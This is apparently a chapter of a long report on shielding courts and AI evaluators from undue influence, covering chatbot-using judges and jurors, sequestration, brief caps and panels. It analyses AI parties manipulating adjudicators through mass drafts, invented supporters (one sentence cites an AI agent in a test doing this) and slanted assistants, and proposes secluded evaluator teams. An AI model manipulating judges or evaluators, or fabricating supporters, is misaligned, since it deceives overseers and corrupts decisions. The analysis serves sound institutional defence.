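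**Logging** is practical, because JudgeGPT already stores judges' prompts and its answers. The court should hold the logs and keep them sealed unless a party gives a good reason to open them, since they record how a judge thinks. An expert could then put the same questions to an unrelated model and compare the answers. To tell whether the assistant changed the judge's mind, the expert would also need to know what she thought beforehand. She could write a short note of her provisional view before asking for a draft, which might also make her less likely to anchor on the draft.

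**Court-run tools** give the supplier less control. Pakistan's judges got JudgeGPT through their own academy, which can check the tool's hidden instructions. But the underlying model belongs to OpenAI, so in a case against OpenAI, the judges' assistant would run on the defendant's model. An outside database, easylaw.ai, also supplied 85 percent of the judicial opinions in JudgeGPT's library.

A court could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer then could not read the judge's questions or quietly change the model during the case, though any slant from training would remain. The large open models that Suttle and Lillis tested were also easier to sway than the large closed ones. On average, stronger advocates won 64 to 70 percent of cases before the open models and 60 to 63 percent before the closed ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier,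 so the gap may have changed.

**Conflict rules for vendors** would treat the assistant much as courts treat a clerk with a conflict of interest. Each supplier would have to disclose which developer's model its product runs on, because the brand name may hide it. If that developer is a party, the court would switch the assistant off for the case and use one from an unrelated company. This would avoid the shortage of judges that would result from recusing every judge who uses a popular chatbot.

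I think this last rule is the most useful of the four, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a slant. But it would not undo what a judge has absorbed from years of using the assistant in other cases. It also works badly when the whole industry has a stake. A ruling that chatbots are products would affect every developer, so every commercial model would come from a company with an interest in the outcome. The judge and her clerks could then do the reading themselves. If the assistant saves anything like the 6 percent that Mehmood and colleagues estimated for a typical district, a court could do without it in a handful of cases a year and lose very little.

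## Publicity, juror research and sequestration

A court can take an AI assistant away from a judge for a single case. Courts have long placed greater restrictions on jurors, sometimes controlling what jurors read, whom they talk to and where they sleep. These restrictions are feasible because jurors usually serve for days or weeks, while judges serve for years.

Courts worry about three kinds of outside influence on jurors. A juror may form a view from the news before the trial, so a court can question prospective jurors and dismiss some of them, move the trial elsewhere (a change of venue), or delay it. A juror may also look up the case during the trial. The usual protection is an admonition, in which the judge tells jurors to avoid some material or to ignore what they have already heard. Finally, someone may contact a juror while the jury is deliberating. Sequestration, the physical isolation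 of jurors, is the strongest protection against contact, and it also prevents research if the court takes away their phones.

### Where courts draw the line on publicity

In 1955 an Indiana court moved Leslie Irvin's murder trial from the county where the killing took place to the next county, where people had followed the same news. The opinion in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961) suggests that state law allowed only one move. Jury selection took about four weeks, during which Irvin's lawyers asked eight times for a delay. Eight of the 12 jurors said they already thought he was guilty, although all of them promised to be fair. The Supreme Court did not trust those promises and set the conviction aside.

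Moving a trial helps little when the coverage is national. According to the opinion on Justia, a Texas court moved the trial of the financier Billie Sol Estes about 500 miles in 1962, but coverage that filled 11 volumes of press clippings had made the case notorious nationwide. The courtroom was full, and some 30 people stood in the aisles.

The leading case on publicity concerns Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor convicted in 1954 of murdering his wife. Newspapers had printed the names and addresses of prospective jurors, and reporters sat a few feet from the jury box. The jurors went home every night, and the judge did little more than suggest that they avoid the coverage. He sequestered them once they began deliberating, but let them make unmonitored phone calls. In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered Ohio to release Sheppard or try him again. According to Oyez, a website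 about the Court, the justices thought the judge should have postponed or moved the trial. He should also have stopped police, lawyers and witnesses from feeding gossip to the press. A second jury acquitted Sheppard.

*Skilling v. United States* (2010) shows how much publicity the Court will tolerate. Jeffrey Skilling had run Enron, the Houston energy company whose collapse in 2001 cost thousands of local people their jobs or savings. He asked for a trial outside Houston, and the judge refused. The judge sent prospective jurors a long questionnaire, then questioned them for about five hours and seated a jury the same day. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court rejected Skilling's claim that the trial was unfair. The majority gave four reasons for not presuming that the jury was biased:

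- the Houston area had about 4.5 million people eligible for jury service
- the coverage was hostile but contained no confession or anything similarly hard to forget
- more than four years had passed between Enron's collapse and the trial
- the jury acquitted Skilling on nine counts

A court can take reassurance from acquittals on some counts only after the trial, and the jury may still have been biased on the others. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that five hours of questioning prospective jurors was too little in a city with so much anger at Enron.

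After *Skilling*, an American judge rarely has to presume that publicity has biased a jury. She asks prospective jurors whether they can put aside what they have heard, and mostly relies on their answers. But *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions*, a review chapter, concludes that many jurors wrongly believe they can ignore the news, and that many judges wrongly believe they can correct the bias. Courts rarely move even death-penalty trials, although coverage of those cases tends to be very negative, according to Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*.

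### Experiments on publicity

In 1999 Nancy Steblay and three other psychologists published a meta-analysis that pooled 44 tests with 5,755 participants. People who had seen negative coverage of a defendant were more likely to find him guilty, as The Jury Expert (2014) explains. The average correlation was 0.16. If the two groups are equal in size and half of all participants convict, about 58 percent of those who saw the coverage would convict, and about 42 percent of those who did not.

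*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a later master's thesis at Purdue University, combined 98 results and found that unfavourable coverage made participants more likely to think the defendant guilty, while favourable coverage made them less likely to. The size of the effect depended on the crime, the medium and the delay before the verdict, among other things.

In the 1999 meta-analysis, publicity had larger effects in studies with a longer gap between the coverage and the judgment. This may be because jurors remember a claim but forget that it came from a newspaper rather than a witness. The gaps in these studies were far shorter than the four years in *Skilling*, so the finding mainly casts doubt on brief postponements.

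Courts also hope that jurors will correct one another. Christine Ruva and Christina Guenther tested this in 2017 with 648 mock jurors. On some juries, everyone had read the same kind of coverage, and others were mixed. The mixed juries were less biased, but bias also spread to other jurors during deliberation (Palo Alto University, *Keep Your Bias to Yourself*). Ruva and Anthony Coy found a similar spread in 2020 with 495 people on 96 juries. Coverage that weakened the prosecution's case had more influence than coverage that strengthened it (University of South Florida, *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors' Ability to Prove Guilt*). Publicity can therefore help a party as well as hurt it, and a party with money could pay for favorable coverage.

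Warning people about bias may not counteract the effect of pretrial publicity. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), students read coverage of a murder case and returned an average of nine days later. Some then watched an educational video about bias before the trial, but the video did not reduce the effect of the coverage.

Jon Bruschke, a communications scholar, thinks researchers have "massively overstated" the power of pretrial publicity (Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*). In a real trial, lawyers spend days presenting evidence, which may outweigh an article that a juror read months earlier. *Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm* (2014) is a partial answer to this objection. The study used a real trial and included 115 local people who had encountered the coverage in their ordinary lives, and the coverage still biased their judgments.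 But they were not the actual jurors, and nobody had questioned them in court to remove the most biased.

### Telling jurors to ignore what they have heard

Lawyers tend to think such instructions are useless. One judge said that if you throw a skunk into the jury box, "you can't instruct the jury not to smell it." *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) collected 33 published experiments, in which the instructions sometimes worked, sometimes had no effect, and sometimes backfired.

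In a 1959 study, jurors learned that the defendant in a car accident case had insurance. Those the judge told to disregard this awarded higher damages than those who got no such instruction. In a 1978 study, sensational evidence influenced verdicts only if a lawyer objected to it or the judge excluded it. This is probably because an instruction draws attention to evidence that jurors might otherwise have overlooked.

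*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. On average, inadmissible evidence still had a small but reliable effect on verdicts after jurors were told to ignore it. Evidence that the judge allowed over a lawyer's objection had more influence than evidence nobody had objected to, so a lawyer takes a risk by objecting.

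Instructions to disregard evidence worked better when the judge gave a reason that jurors could accept. In a 1997 experiment with a secretly recorded phone call, jurors ignored the recording when the judge called it unreliable, but did so less consistently when he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. An illegal recording may still be accurate, so a juror who wants to reach the right answer may want to use it. In another experiment that year, jurors disregarded inadmissible material when they had grounds to suspect the motives of whoever introduced it. But in a 1995 study, jurors ignored a previous conviction only when the judge gave no legal explanation.

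Sklansky argues that some weaknesses of mock-jury studies make instructions look less effective than they are. Suppose 40 percent of jurors would convict without a piece of evidence, 60 percent with it, and 50 percent if the judge then told them to ignore it. The instruction has removed half the effect, but researchers who compared only the 50 and 40 percent groups would conclude that the instruction failed. Several studies made only that comparison. Most mock-jury studies also left out deliberation, but the few that included it generally found that jurors followed instructions better, partly because they reminded one another of the rules.

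Many of the participants were students, and all of them knew that nobody would go to prison. Sklansky reports that mock and real jurors still seem to reason in similar ways. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* points out that realistic trials are also expensive to stage, so some researchers use transcripts or audio recordings.

### Jurors who search online

For her 2010 report *Are Juries Fair?*, Cheryl Thomas surveyed 668 jurors in England and Wales. Five percent of those in ordinary cases and 12 percent of those in high-profile cases admitted that they had looked online for information about their case. If jurors act independently, those rates imply that 46 percent of ordinary juries and 78 percent of high-profile ones have at least one member who searches. The true figures may be higher, because jurors may be reluctant to admit that they broke the judge's instructions.

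Judges seldom find out when jurors break the rules on outside communication. In a 2011 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, 30 of 508 judges said they had ever detected a juror using social media during a trial or deliberations. One juror in the New York murder trial of a doctor, Robert Neulander, exchanged some 7,000 text messages while she served. The New York State Bar Association's *The Juror Who Exchanged 7,000 Text Messages* reports that the conviction would probably have stood if an alternate juror had not phoned a defence lawyer after the verdict. A forensic examination then showed that the juror who sent the texts had deleted scores of messages and her whole browsing history, according to New York Appellate Digest. The state's highest court ordered a new trial, saying that her conduct left it no alternative (ABA Journal's *Doc convicted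 of murder gets new trial because of juror's texts*).

Even a small piece of juror research can undo a verdict. In Colorado, a juror who was himself a lawyer looked up a legal definition concerning evidence of character and took it into the jury room. The trial judge thought this harmless, but an appeal court ordered a new trial. It asked whether there was "a reasonable possibility that the verdict was influenced", in a case that depended largely on one person's word against another's (Colorado Politics' *Lawyer who brought outside legal information into jury room* (2024)). Under that test, the court does not have to establish what the jurors would otherwise have decided.

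### Jurors and chatbots

On 16 June 2026, two American judges stopped cases because of jurors' research. In Los Angeles, a judge declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown because a juror had searched online and told others the results (Curcio, 2026, *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*). In Georgia, a prospective juror in a murder case had asked ChatGPT about it and shared the answer with others waiting for jury selection. The judge held the prospective juror in contempt, dismissed the whole group and rescheduled jury selection for November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

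The Georgia case seems to be the only reported one so far in which a juror consulted a chatbot about the trial, but reported cases are a poor measure of how often this happens. The court clerk heard about this one because the juror talked, and a juror who keeps the chatbot's answer to herself will probably escape notice. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) notes that half of Americans reported using chatbots in 2026, up from a third in 2024. It found no report of a court overturning a civil verdict over a juror's chatbot use, and recommends that judges ask prospective jurors about AI and mention it explicitly in jury instructions.

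When a juror finds a news article through a search engine, the court can usually find and assess the same page. A chatbot may instead combine several sources, add something false and then answer the juror's objections. Because another person who asks the same question may get a different answer, the court needs the juror's account history to know what she read.

Jurors also bring attitudes about chatbots to court, and telling them not to do research during the trial does not remove those attitudes. At a 2026 trial over the Pacific Palisades fire in California, prosecutors used the defendant's ChatGPT conversations as evidence against him. The jury split 10–2 in his favour, and one juror, a frequent ChatGPT user, resented the prosecutors' use of the conversations (TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (2026)).

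### Contact during deliberation

In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court held that private communication with a juror about a pending case is presumptively prejudicial. The presumption has limits. In a more recent case, *Briscoe*, jurors had trouble playing a video during deliberations and asked for a technician, who came into the jury room. A federal appeal court let the result stand, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. In another case, an Indiana appeal court cancelled a $60.7 million verdict against Tesla because the trial judge had talked privately with a deadlocked jury about a possible mistrial (Kang, 2026, *Ind. Judge's Chat With Tesla Crash Jurors Undoes $60M Verdict*).

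Investigating jurors' outside contact afterwards is hard to do without intruding on them. In September 2026 a Massachusetts murder trial ended with 11 jurors ready to clear the defendant of criminal responsibility and one who disagreed. The defendant's lawyer asked the court for records of that juror's calls and texts during deliberations, alleging that he had used a phone, which the state prohibits (Casey, 2026, *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*). The allegation is unproven. Jurors who expect such requests may become reluctant to hold out against the majority. If the court had collected jurors' phones each morning, the lawyer would have had much less reason to request the records.

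### How sequestration works

Court officers take sequestered jurors to a hotel, confiscate their devices and drive them to and from court. They screen newspapers, television and mail, and supervise calls and family visits. The jury that acquitted George Zimmerman in Florida in 2013 spent 22 nights in a hotel, which reportedly cost $33,000.

Full sequestration is now rare. New York once required juries in all criminal cases to be sequestered overnight during deliberations, but it relaxed the rule in 1995 and abolished it in 2001. Some judges sequester jurors only for deliberations, as in the 2021 trial of the police officer Derek Chauvin for the murder of George Floyd. That costs less than full sequestration, but jurors go home each day with their phones until deliberations begin.

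A common worry is that sequestered jurors will agree on a verdict just to get home. English courts once kept jurors without food, drink or heat to make them agree. The jury in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial was sequestered for 265 days and reached its verdict in less than four hours. The jurors may have hurried to get home, or they may have made up their minds during nine months of evidence. Researchers could not ethically isolate people for that long to test whether sequestration rushes verdicts.

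A long sequestration also changes who can serve. People with young children or small businesses ask to be excused, and those who remain may not represent the community. Isolation is also never complete, because jurors still talk to their guards. In *Parker v. Gladden* (1966), a bailiff escorting a sequestered jury called the defendant a "wicked fellow" and said he was guilty. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

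### When the party is an AI system

Suppose a jury has to decide whether a chatbot's developer is liable for harming a user, and most of the jurors use that chatbot. The judge tells them not to do any research. A juror may still ask the chatbot what "negligence" means, or tell it that she has had an upsetting day in court, without thinking of either as research. If an answer was slanted, she would have to notice the slant to resist its influence.

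A better admonition would name the product and forbid jurors to use it for anything until the trial ends. The judge could explain that the developer has a stake in the verdict and that the other side cannot correct the chatbot's answers to jurors. The experiments suggest that jurors follow instructions more readily when they have a reason to distrust the source of the information. But a juror who relies on the chatbot at work might struggle to follow the rule for a month.

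The usual remedies for pretrial publicity work badly when the party is a widely used chatbot. Moving the trial to another county doesn't help if people use the chatbot everywhere. Delay helped in *Skilling* because news coverage of Enron faded, but jurors would go on using the chatbot while they waited. Lawyers can ask prospective jurors how often they use it, but few people could say how it has changed their views. A jury may also happen to include no non-users, who might question assumptions that users share. If 80 percent of the public use the chatbot, about 7 percent of randomly drawn 12-person juries will consist entirely of users, and if 95 percent use it, about 54 percent will.

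Sequestration is much more effective. An AI system, however fast or persuasive, can reach a juror who has no device only through other people. But she still brings in whatever she absorbed beforehand. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a single conversation had mostly worn off five to ten months later. If it faded at a constant rate, only 12 to 23 percent of it would be gone after three weeks of sequestration. The real figure could be higher, because people often forget fastest at first, or lower, if years of daily use have a more lasting effect than one conversation.

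A court could not sequester a standing judge for her whole career, and sequestering her for even a single case would be impractical because it may take months while she hears others. The nearest equivalent is an exposure rule that bars her from using a party's system while its case is pending. At home, her compliance would depend on her honesty, as it does for jurors who are admonished but go home each night.

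Evaluators could go further and live in seclusion while they decide, because some of their decisions take only days or weeks. In China, the people who write the national college entrance exam live in seclusion until students have taken it. This is meant to keep the questions from leaking, but the same arrangement would also shield evaluators from outside influence. One team could test an AI system in the usual way, and a second could then read the records in a building without internet access and decide whether the system passed. At the Zimmerman jury's rate, two weeks would cost about $21,000 for lodging and supervision, plus salaries.

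The second team would have to work without the system it was judging, and perhaps without any AI help. Six people each reading 120,000 words a day could read 7.2 million words in ten days. Tests of AI agents may well produce more than that, so someone would have to choose what the team reads. An open-weight model from another developer, running on a computer inside the building, could help search the test output.

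## Limits on the length and time of argument

Even a physically isolated judge has to read what the parties submit, and a party can easily submit more than she has time to read. Most courts therefore limit the length of written arguments and the time for spoken ones.

A cap makes each party choose among its arguments. Suppose a company has ten arguments for its appeal, each needing 2,000 words. Without a cap, it can make all ten and leave the judge to look for the good ones. Under a 13,000-word cap, it has room for six, so it drops the four it thinks are weakest. The company's lawyers, who know the case best, then do some of the sorting that the judge would otherwise have to do.

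Caps also reduce the richer side's advantage. If one side can pay for 100,000 words and the other for 13,000, the poorer side has to answer nearly eight times as much as it can write. A cap gives both sides the same space, although the richer side can still pay for better writing.

The judge's attention is limited too. At 250 words a minute, a 13,000-word brief takes her 52 minutes to read. If the briefs are too long to finish, she has to skim them or trust a summary from a clerk or an AI assistant.

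### From water clocks to word counts

Athenian courts timed speeches with a *klepsydra*, a pot that drained through a small hole. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the time allowed in private lawsuits depended on the sum at stake. A surviving pot empties in about six minutes, which implies roughly 30 minutes for the first speech in the largest cases and 15 in the smallest. An attendant stopped the water while a clerk read out laws or testimony, so the limit applied to argument but not to evidence.

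The US Supreme Court once let lawyers talk for days, and heard *McCulloch v. Maryland* over nine of them in 1819. It now ordinarily gives each side 30 minutes. Written arguments in federal appeals have word limits:

| Document | Federal appeals courts | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Main brief | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Reply brief | 6,500 | 6,000 |
| Supporting brief from a private outside group | 6,500 | 8,000 |

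Main briefs in the federal appeals courts could be up to 14,000 words long until December 2016. Federal rulemakers first proposed lowering the limit to 12,500 words, then settled on 13,000 after many appellate lawyers objected.

### Whether longer briefs win

The evidence does not support appeal judges' frequent complaint that long briefs are less persuasive. *Too Many Notes*, by Sisk and Heise, found that longer briefs from the party appealing were strongly correlated with success in civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, by Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), looked at three federal appeals courts and found no evidence that short briefs persuade more.

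Padding a brief would probably not help, though. An appellant with a complicated case and several real errors has more to write about and a better chance of winning, which is roughly the explanation Sisk and Heise suggest. Courts also limited the length of most of these briefs, so the studies can't show what happens when one side files ten times the limit.

The main objection to tight caps is that they hurt complex cases. The law professor William Baude told the ABA Journal that lower limits will force lawyers to leave out some arguments that could have won. Those arguments are often lost permanently, because appeals courts usually refuse to consider an argument that the opening brief omitted. Caps also hurt appellants more than their opponents, because an appellant may have to explain a ten-week trial before it can show what went wrong, while its opponent needs only one good reason to uphold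 the judgment.

Courts allow longer briefs on request, and the Ninth Circuit kept the 14,000-word limit. This seems right as long as judges grant the extra words because the case is complex. A party should not get them merely for producing a lot of material, since an AI system can do that on any subject.

### The growth in filings

Word limits usually apply to each document, and courts rarely limit the number of documents. That mattered less when each document took days to write.

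The best data come from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11 percent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in simpler kinds of cases, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosures.

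Cases with a self-represented party also generate more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events). By the second quarter of 2025, the average such case had 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were also more of these cases, the total number of entries per court was 158 percent above its earlier average. Cases where both sides had lawyers grew too, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so lawyers may also be using AI to write more.

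Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says rising consumer debt is another possible cause, and notes that self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession (MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). But that earlier rise was nearly 13 percent over six years, compared with close to 80 percent over three years in the recent one.

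Two other studies support a link with AI but do not prove it. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions as a comparison group and estimated a relative increase of 6.6 points by fiscal 2025. All three authors work for an AI company that publishes legal benchmarks. Their comparison can rule out changes that affected every kind of case in a district, but not, for example, a wave of consumer debt, which could produce the same gap because it would have brought few extra petitions from prisoners.

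The documents also contain direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

The extra filings may have some merit. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases ended in much the same ways as before. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of other complaints. Most of the people who filed them seemed to be first-time filers, so a few obsessive litigants can't explain the trend.

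Applications to Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, have also risen, from just over 30,000 a year until 2023 to 44,075 in 2024–25 (Haros and Kneller, 2026). With two months left in the following year, the Commission had already received nearly as many (The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims*). Its president, Adam Hatcher, called AI the only reasonable explanation for most of the growth, and said he first suspected it from the language of the applications (iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*).

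### How courts have responded

Many courts have started with disclosure rules. In *President's statement*, Hatcher (2026) published draft guidance that would require people to say when they had used AI to prepare a document. The Northern District of Texas requires this disclosure on the first page of a brief. *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*, a commentary by the law firm Gadens, objects that such rules improve the quality of filings without reducing their number. Someone who discloses the use of AI and checks every citation can still bring a hopeless claim.

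Other judges have acted against individuals. After a Minnesota man's handwritten complaint failed, he made 50 more filings with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. The judge dismissed the case and ordered staff to shred anything else he sent (Thubron, *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*). In November 2026 a Florida appeals court ordered its clerk to reject filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing signs them. He had filed more than 70 documents, many of them written with AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings*). A lawyer charges money to sign a filing and puts their licence at risk, so the requirement restores some of the deterrent that AI removed. But judges issue these orders only after the court has received many filings, and each order stops only one person.

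Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal has taken a third approach by answering less. She warned that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for irrelevant AI-written submissions and will not always have time to explain why an argument is baseless (Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). This saves her time, but a judge who stops reading closely may miss the one good point in a bad filing, and people without lawyers are the most likely to submit such filings.

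### Judge Rosenstengel's order

On 30 November 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in East St Louis, Illinois, barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI while presenting an argument or during trial. At a hearing that month, the lawyer for a man suing his former employer, US Steel, had answered nearly all of her questions by reading from an AI system on his phone. He continued after she told him to argue the case himself, according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*.

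The judge did not punish the lawyer, and she found no invented citations in his written filings. She objected that he had stopped exercising judgment. Her order applies only in her courtroom, and in a footnote at the end she asks any AI agent that reads it to remind users that courts generally disapprove of the practice (IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*).

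The order also limits oral argument to the speed at which a person can think and talk, though she did not give this as a reason for it. A lawyer may still ask an AI system to prepare answers to 500 likely questions the night before, but he has to remember them. The ban is easy to enforce against a phone but would be much harder to enforce against an earpiece.

The lawyer argued in his defence that AI helps employees take on companies with far more resources. He has a point, because a large company can send several lawyers who pass each other notes, and the order does not restrict this. A court that wants to keep the equalising effect of time limits could restrict such note-passing too.

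### Whether the experimental result carries over

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI models lost their lead over coached debaters when the models' arguments were limited to roughly human length and speed. Such a limit works without anyone having to notice a false claim, prove a motive or find an uninfluenced judge.

But a court's cap differs from the experimental one. The rules limit a brief's total length and set a deadline, without restricting how fast a party writes it. The length limit is also generous by comparison, since a 13,000-word brief would hold 44 of the unrestricted models' 294-word replies. A judge reading the brief can at least stop and check a claim.

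Another difference is that a lawyer might write five versions of a brief, while an AI party can write thousands, all within the word limit, and file the best. If a system's drafts shifted readers by 10 points on average, and the effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the best of five drafts would average about 12.3 points and the best of 1,000 about 16.5. The party would have to guess which draft was best, perhaps by testing them on a model of the judge. If its guesses had a correlation of 0.5 with the real effects, the gain from choosing among drafts would halve, and its choice from 1,000 would average about 13.2 points.

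### Twenty supporting briefs

A party can also get around a limit by having others argue its side. In US appeals, outsiders may file a brief as *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), though a private group needs the court's permission if an opponent objects.

Suppose an AI developer appeals a ruling that its chatbot is a defective product. It files a main brief of 13,000 words, and twenty user groups, business associations and software companies each file 6,500 words in support. The developer's side has 143,000 words, 11 times the cap on a main brief. The Supreme Court received more than 140 supporting briefs in its 2022 abortion case, *Dobbs*, so twenty is not an extreme number.

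The injured user has no supporting briefs and files 13,000 words. A judge with four hours for the case can read about 60,000 words. After reading the user's brief, she has time for 47,000 of the 143,000 words from the developer's side, so she must choose which third to read, and 78 percent of what she reads still comes from that side. If each brief supporting the developer makes ten factual claims, the user has 65 words to answer each claim, even if he writes about nothing else.

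Federal rules require a supporting brief to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and whether a party helped pay for it. If each group asked the developer's chatbot to draft its brief, it could truthfully answer no to both questions. The groups might not know of one another. An AI party could also invent its supporters, as the agent in AISI's test did.

Trial courts have the same weakness even when no outside groups are involved. In one employment case, a self-represented plaintiff filed 29 motions and sent the employer 236 written questions, according to a law firm quoted in Mondaq's *Hey Claude*. All 29 motions could have met the page limit, which applies to each motion separately.

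### What a cap for an AI party would have to limit

A cap that works against an AI party would have to cover more than the length of a document:

- **The total for each side.** One allowance would cover every motion and brief in the case. Outside supporters would share a second allowance of perhaps 13,000 words, and the court would choose which of them could use it. Without that choice, an opponent could use up the allowance by filing bad briefs in the party's favour.
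- **The number of factual claims.** Persuasion in the experiments rose with the number of claims, including false ones, and an AI system can fit many into a short text. A court could require a numbered list with evidence for each claim and ignore anything beyond the first 50.
- **The pace.** Fixed filing dates, with enough time between them for a person to check what the other side wrote, would matter more than the speed of drafting. At a live hearing, a rule like Rosenstengel's would do the same job.
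- **Who is really speaking.** Each filer would have to prove its identity and disclose which AI system drafted its brief, as well as who paid.

A court cannot count the drafts that a party throws away. It could offer the other side a comparable AI system, which would reduce the developer's advantage but leave the judge with two highly optimised briefs.

The experimental limits would apply most directly when an evaluator questions a system in conversation. She could limit its replies to about 50 words and delay each by a minute and a half. These limits would be a bad way to test the system's work, because a program or a medical report may need thousands of words, so she could apply them only when the system explains or defends what it has done.

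## Panels instead of single judges

Even with strict limits on argument, a party before a single judge needs to win over only one person. Many appeal courts therefore sit in panels. This can protect a decision because a party has to corrupt more people, the members' independent mistakes partly cancel out, and members who discuss the case can catch one another's errors.

A court can have some of these benefits without the others. Athenian jurors voted without discussing the case, so a briber had to pay many of them, but no juror could correct another's mistake. If two junior judges always follow the presiding judge, a party needs to influence only her, and the panel makes the same mistakes she would make alone.

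### More people to corrupt

Suppose a party deserves to lose, and each honest judge has a 70 percent chance of seeing that. A single honest judge rules for it 30 percent of the time, and a bribed one always does. A panel of three honest judges rules for it 22 percent of the time. If the party bribes one of them, it wins unless both of the others vote against it, so its chance rises to 51 percent. On a panel of nine, one bribe raises its chance only from 10 to 19 percent, and it needs five bribes to be certain of winning.

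A panel of three is a weaker defence against bribery than it looks, because a party that bribes one judge can win if another makes an honest mistake in the party's favour.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The figures for honest panels follow from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the panel grows. The judges need not be equally good. *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of the theorem that use their average accuracy.

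If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 percent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 percent, so the majority is right in 78.4 percent.

Now suppose that a newspaper or a popular AI system pushes every judge toward the wrong answer.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 65% | 72% | 83% |
| 45% | 43% | 38% |

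A push that lowers each judge's accuracy from 70 to 45 percent, a drop of 25 percentage points, lowers the accuracy of a panel of three by 36 points and that of a panel of nine by 52. By the same theorem, when each judge's accuracy is below 50 percent, adding judges makes the wrong answer more likely. A weaker push that leaves each judge at 65 percent does much less damage. The danger is greatest in close cases, where a small push can bring most judges below 50 percent.

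The theorem fails in this example because the judges are no longer more likely to be right than wrong, even though they still make their mistakes independently. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that it may be a mistake to apply the theorem to voters without evidence that they are competent.

### Correlated errors

A shared influence can also make judges err on the same cases. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies this with an opinion-leader model, in which voters have independent views but may adopt the leader's instead.

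An AI assistant could influence a panel as the leader does. Suppose nine judges use the same assistant, and in each case each judge has a 50 percent chance of adopting its answer and otherwise decides independently. The assistant is right 70 percent of the time, as is each judge when deciding independently. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right only 75 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for nine independent judges. When the assistant is wrong, the majority is right only 17 percent of the time.

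A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same cases. The formula works because the variance of the average of *n* votes is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the votes were independent.

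In the example, *ρ* is 0.25, the chance that two judges both adopt the assistant's answer. The nine judges are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3 independent ones. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*, which is 4. The formula is only a rough guide to accuracy, since three independent judges would be right 78 percent of the time, not 75.

A low correlation between judges' errors does not rule out influence over the whole pool of judges. Suppose an AI developer is a party in 5 percent of a court's cases, and its influence lowers each judge's accuracy from 70 to 45 percent in those cases only. The correlation across all cases would be only about 0.01, and a panel of nine would seem equivalent to about eight independent judges. But the panel would be right in only 38 percent of the developer's cases. A researcher would have to measure accuracy in those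 cases separately to detect the influence.

### How colleagues change a judge's vote

Real judges also talk to one another. A panel effect is a change in a judge's vote caused by who else sits on the panel. US federal appeals courts assign judges to panels of three more or less at random, so researchers can compare how similar judges vote with different colleagues.

*Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (Revesz, 1997) found that in that court's environmental cases, the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted her vote better than her own ideology did.

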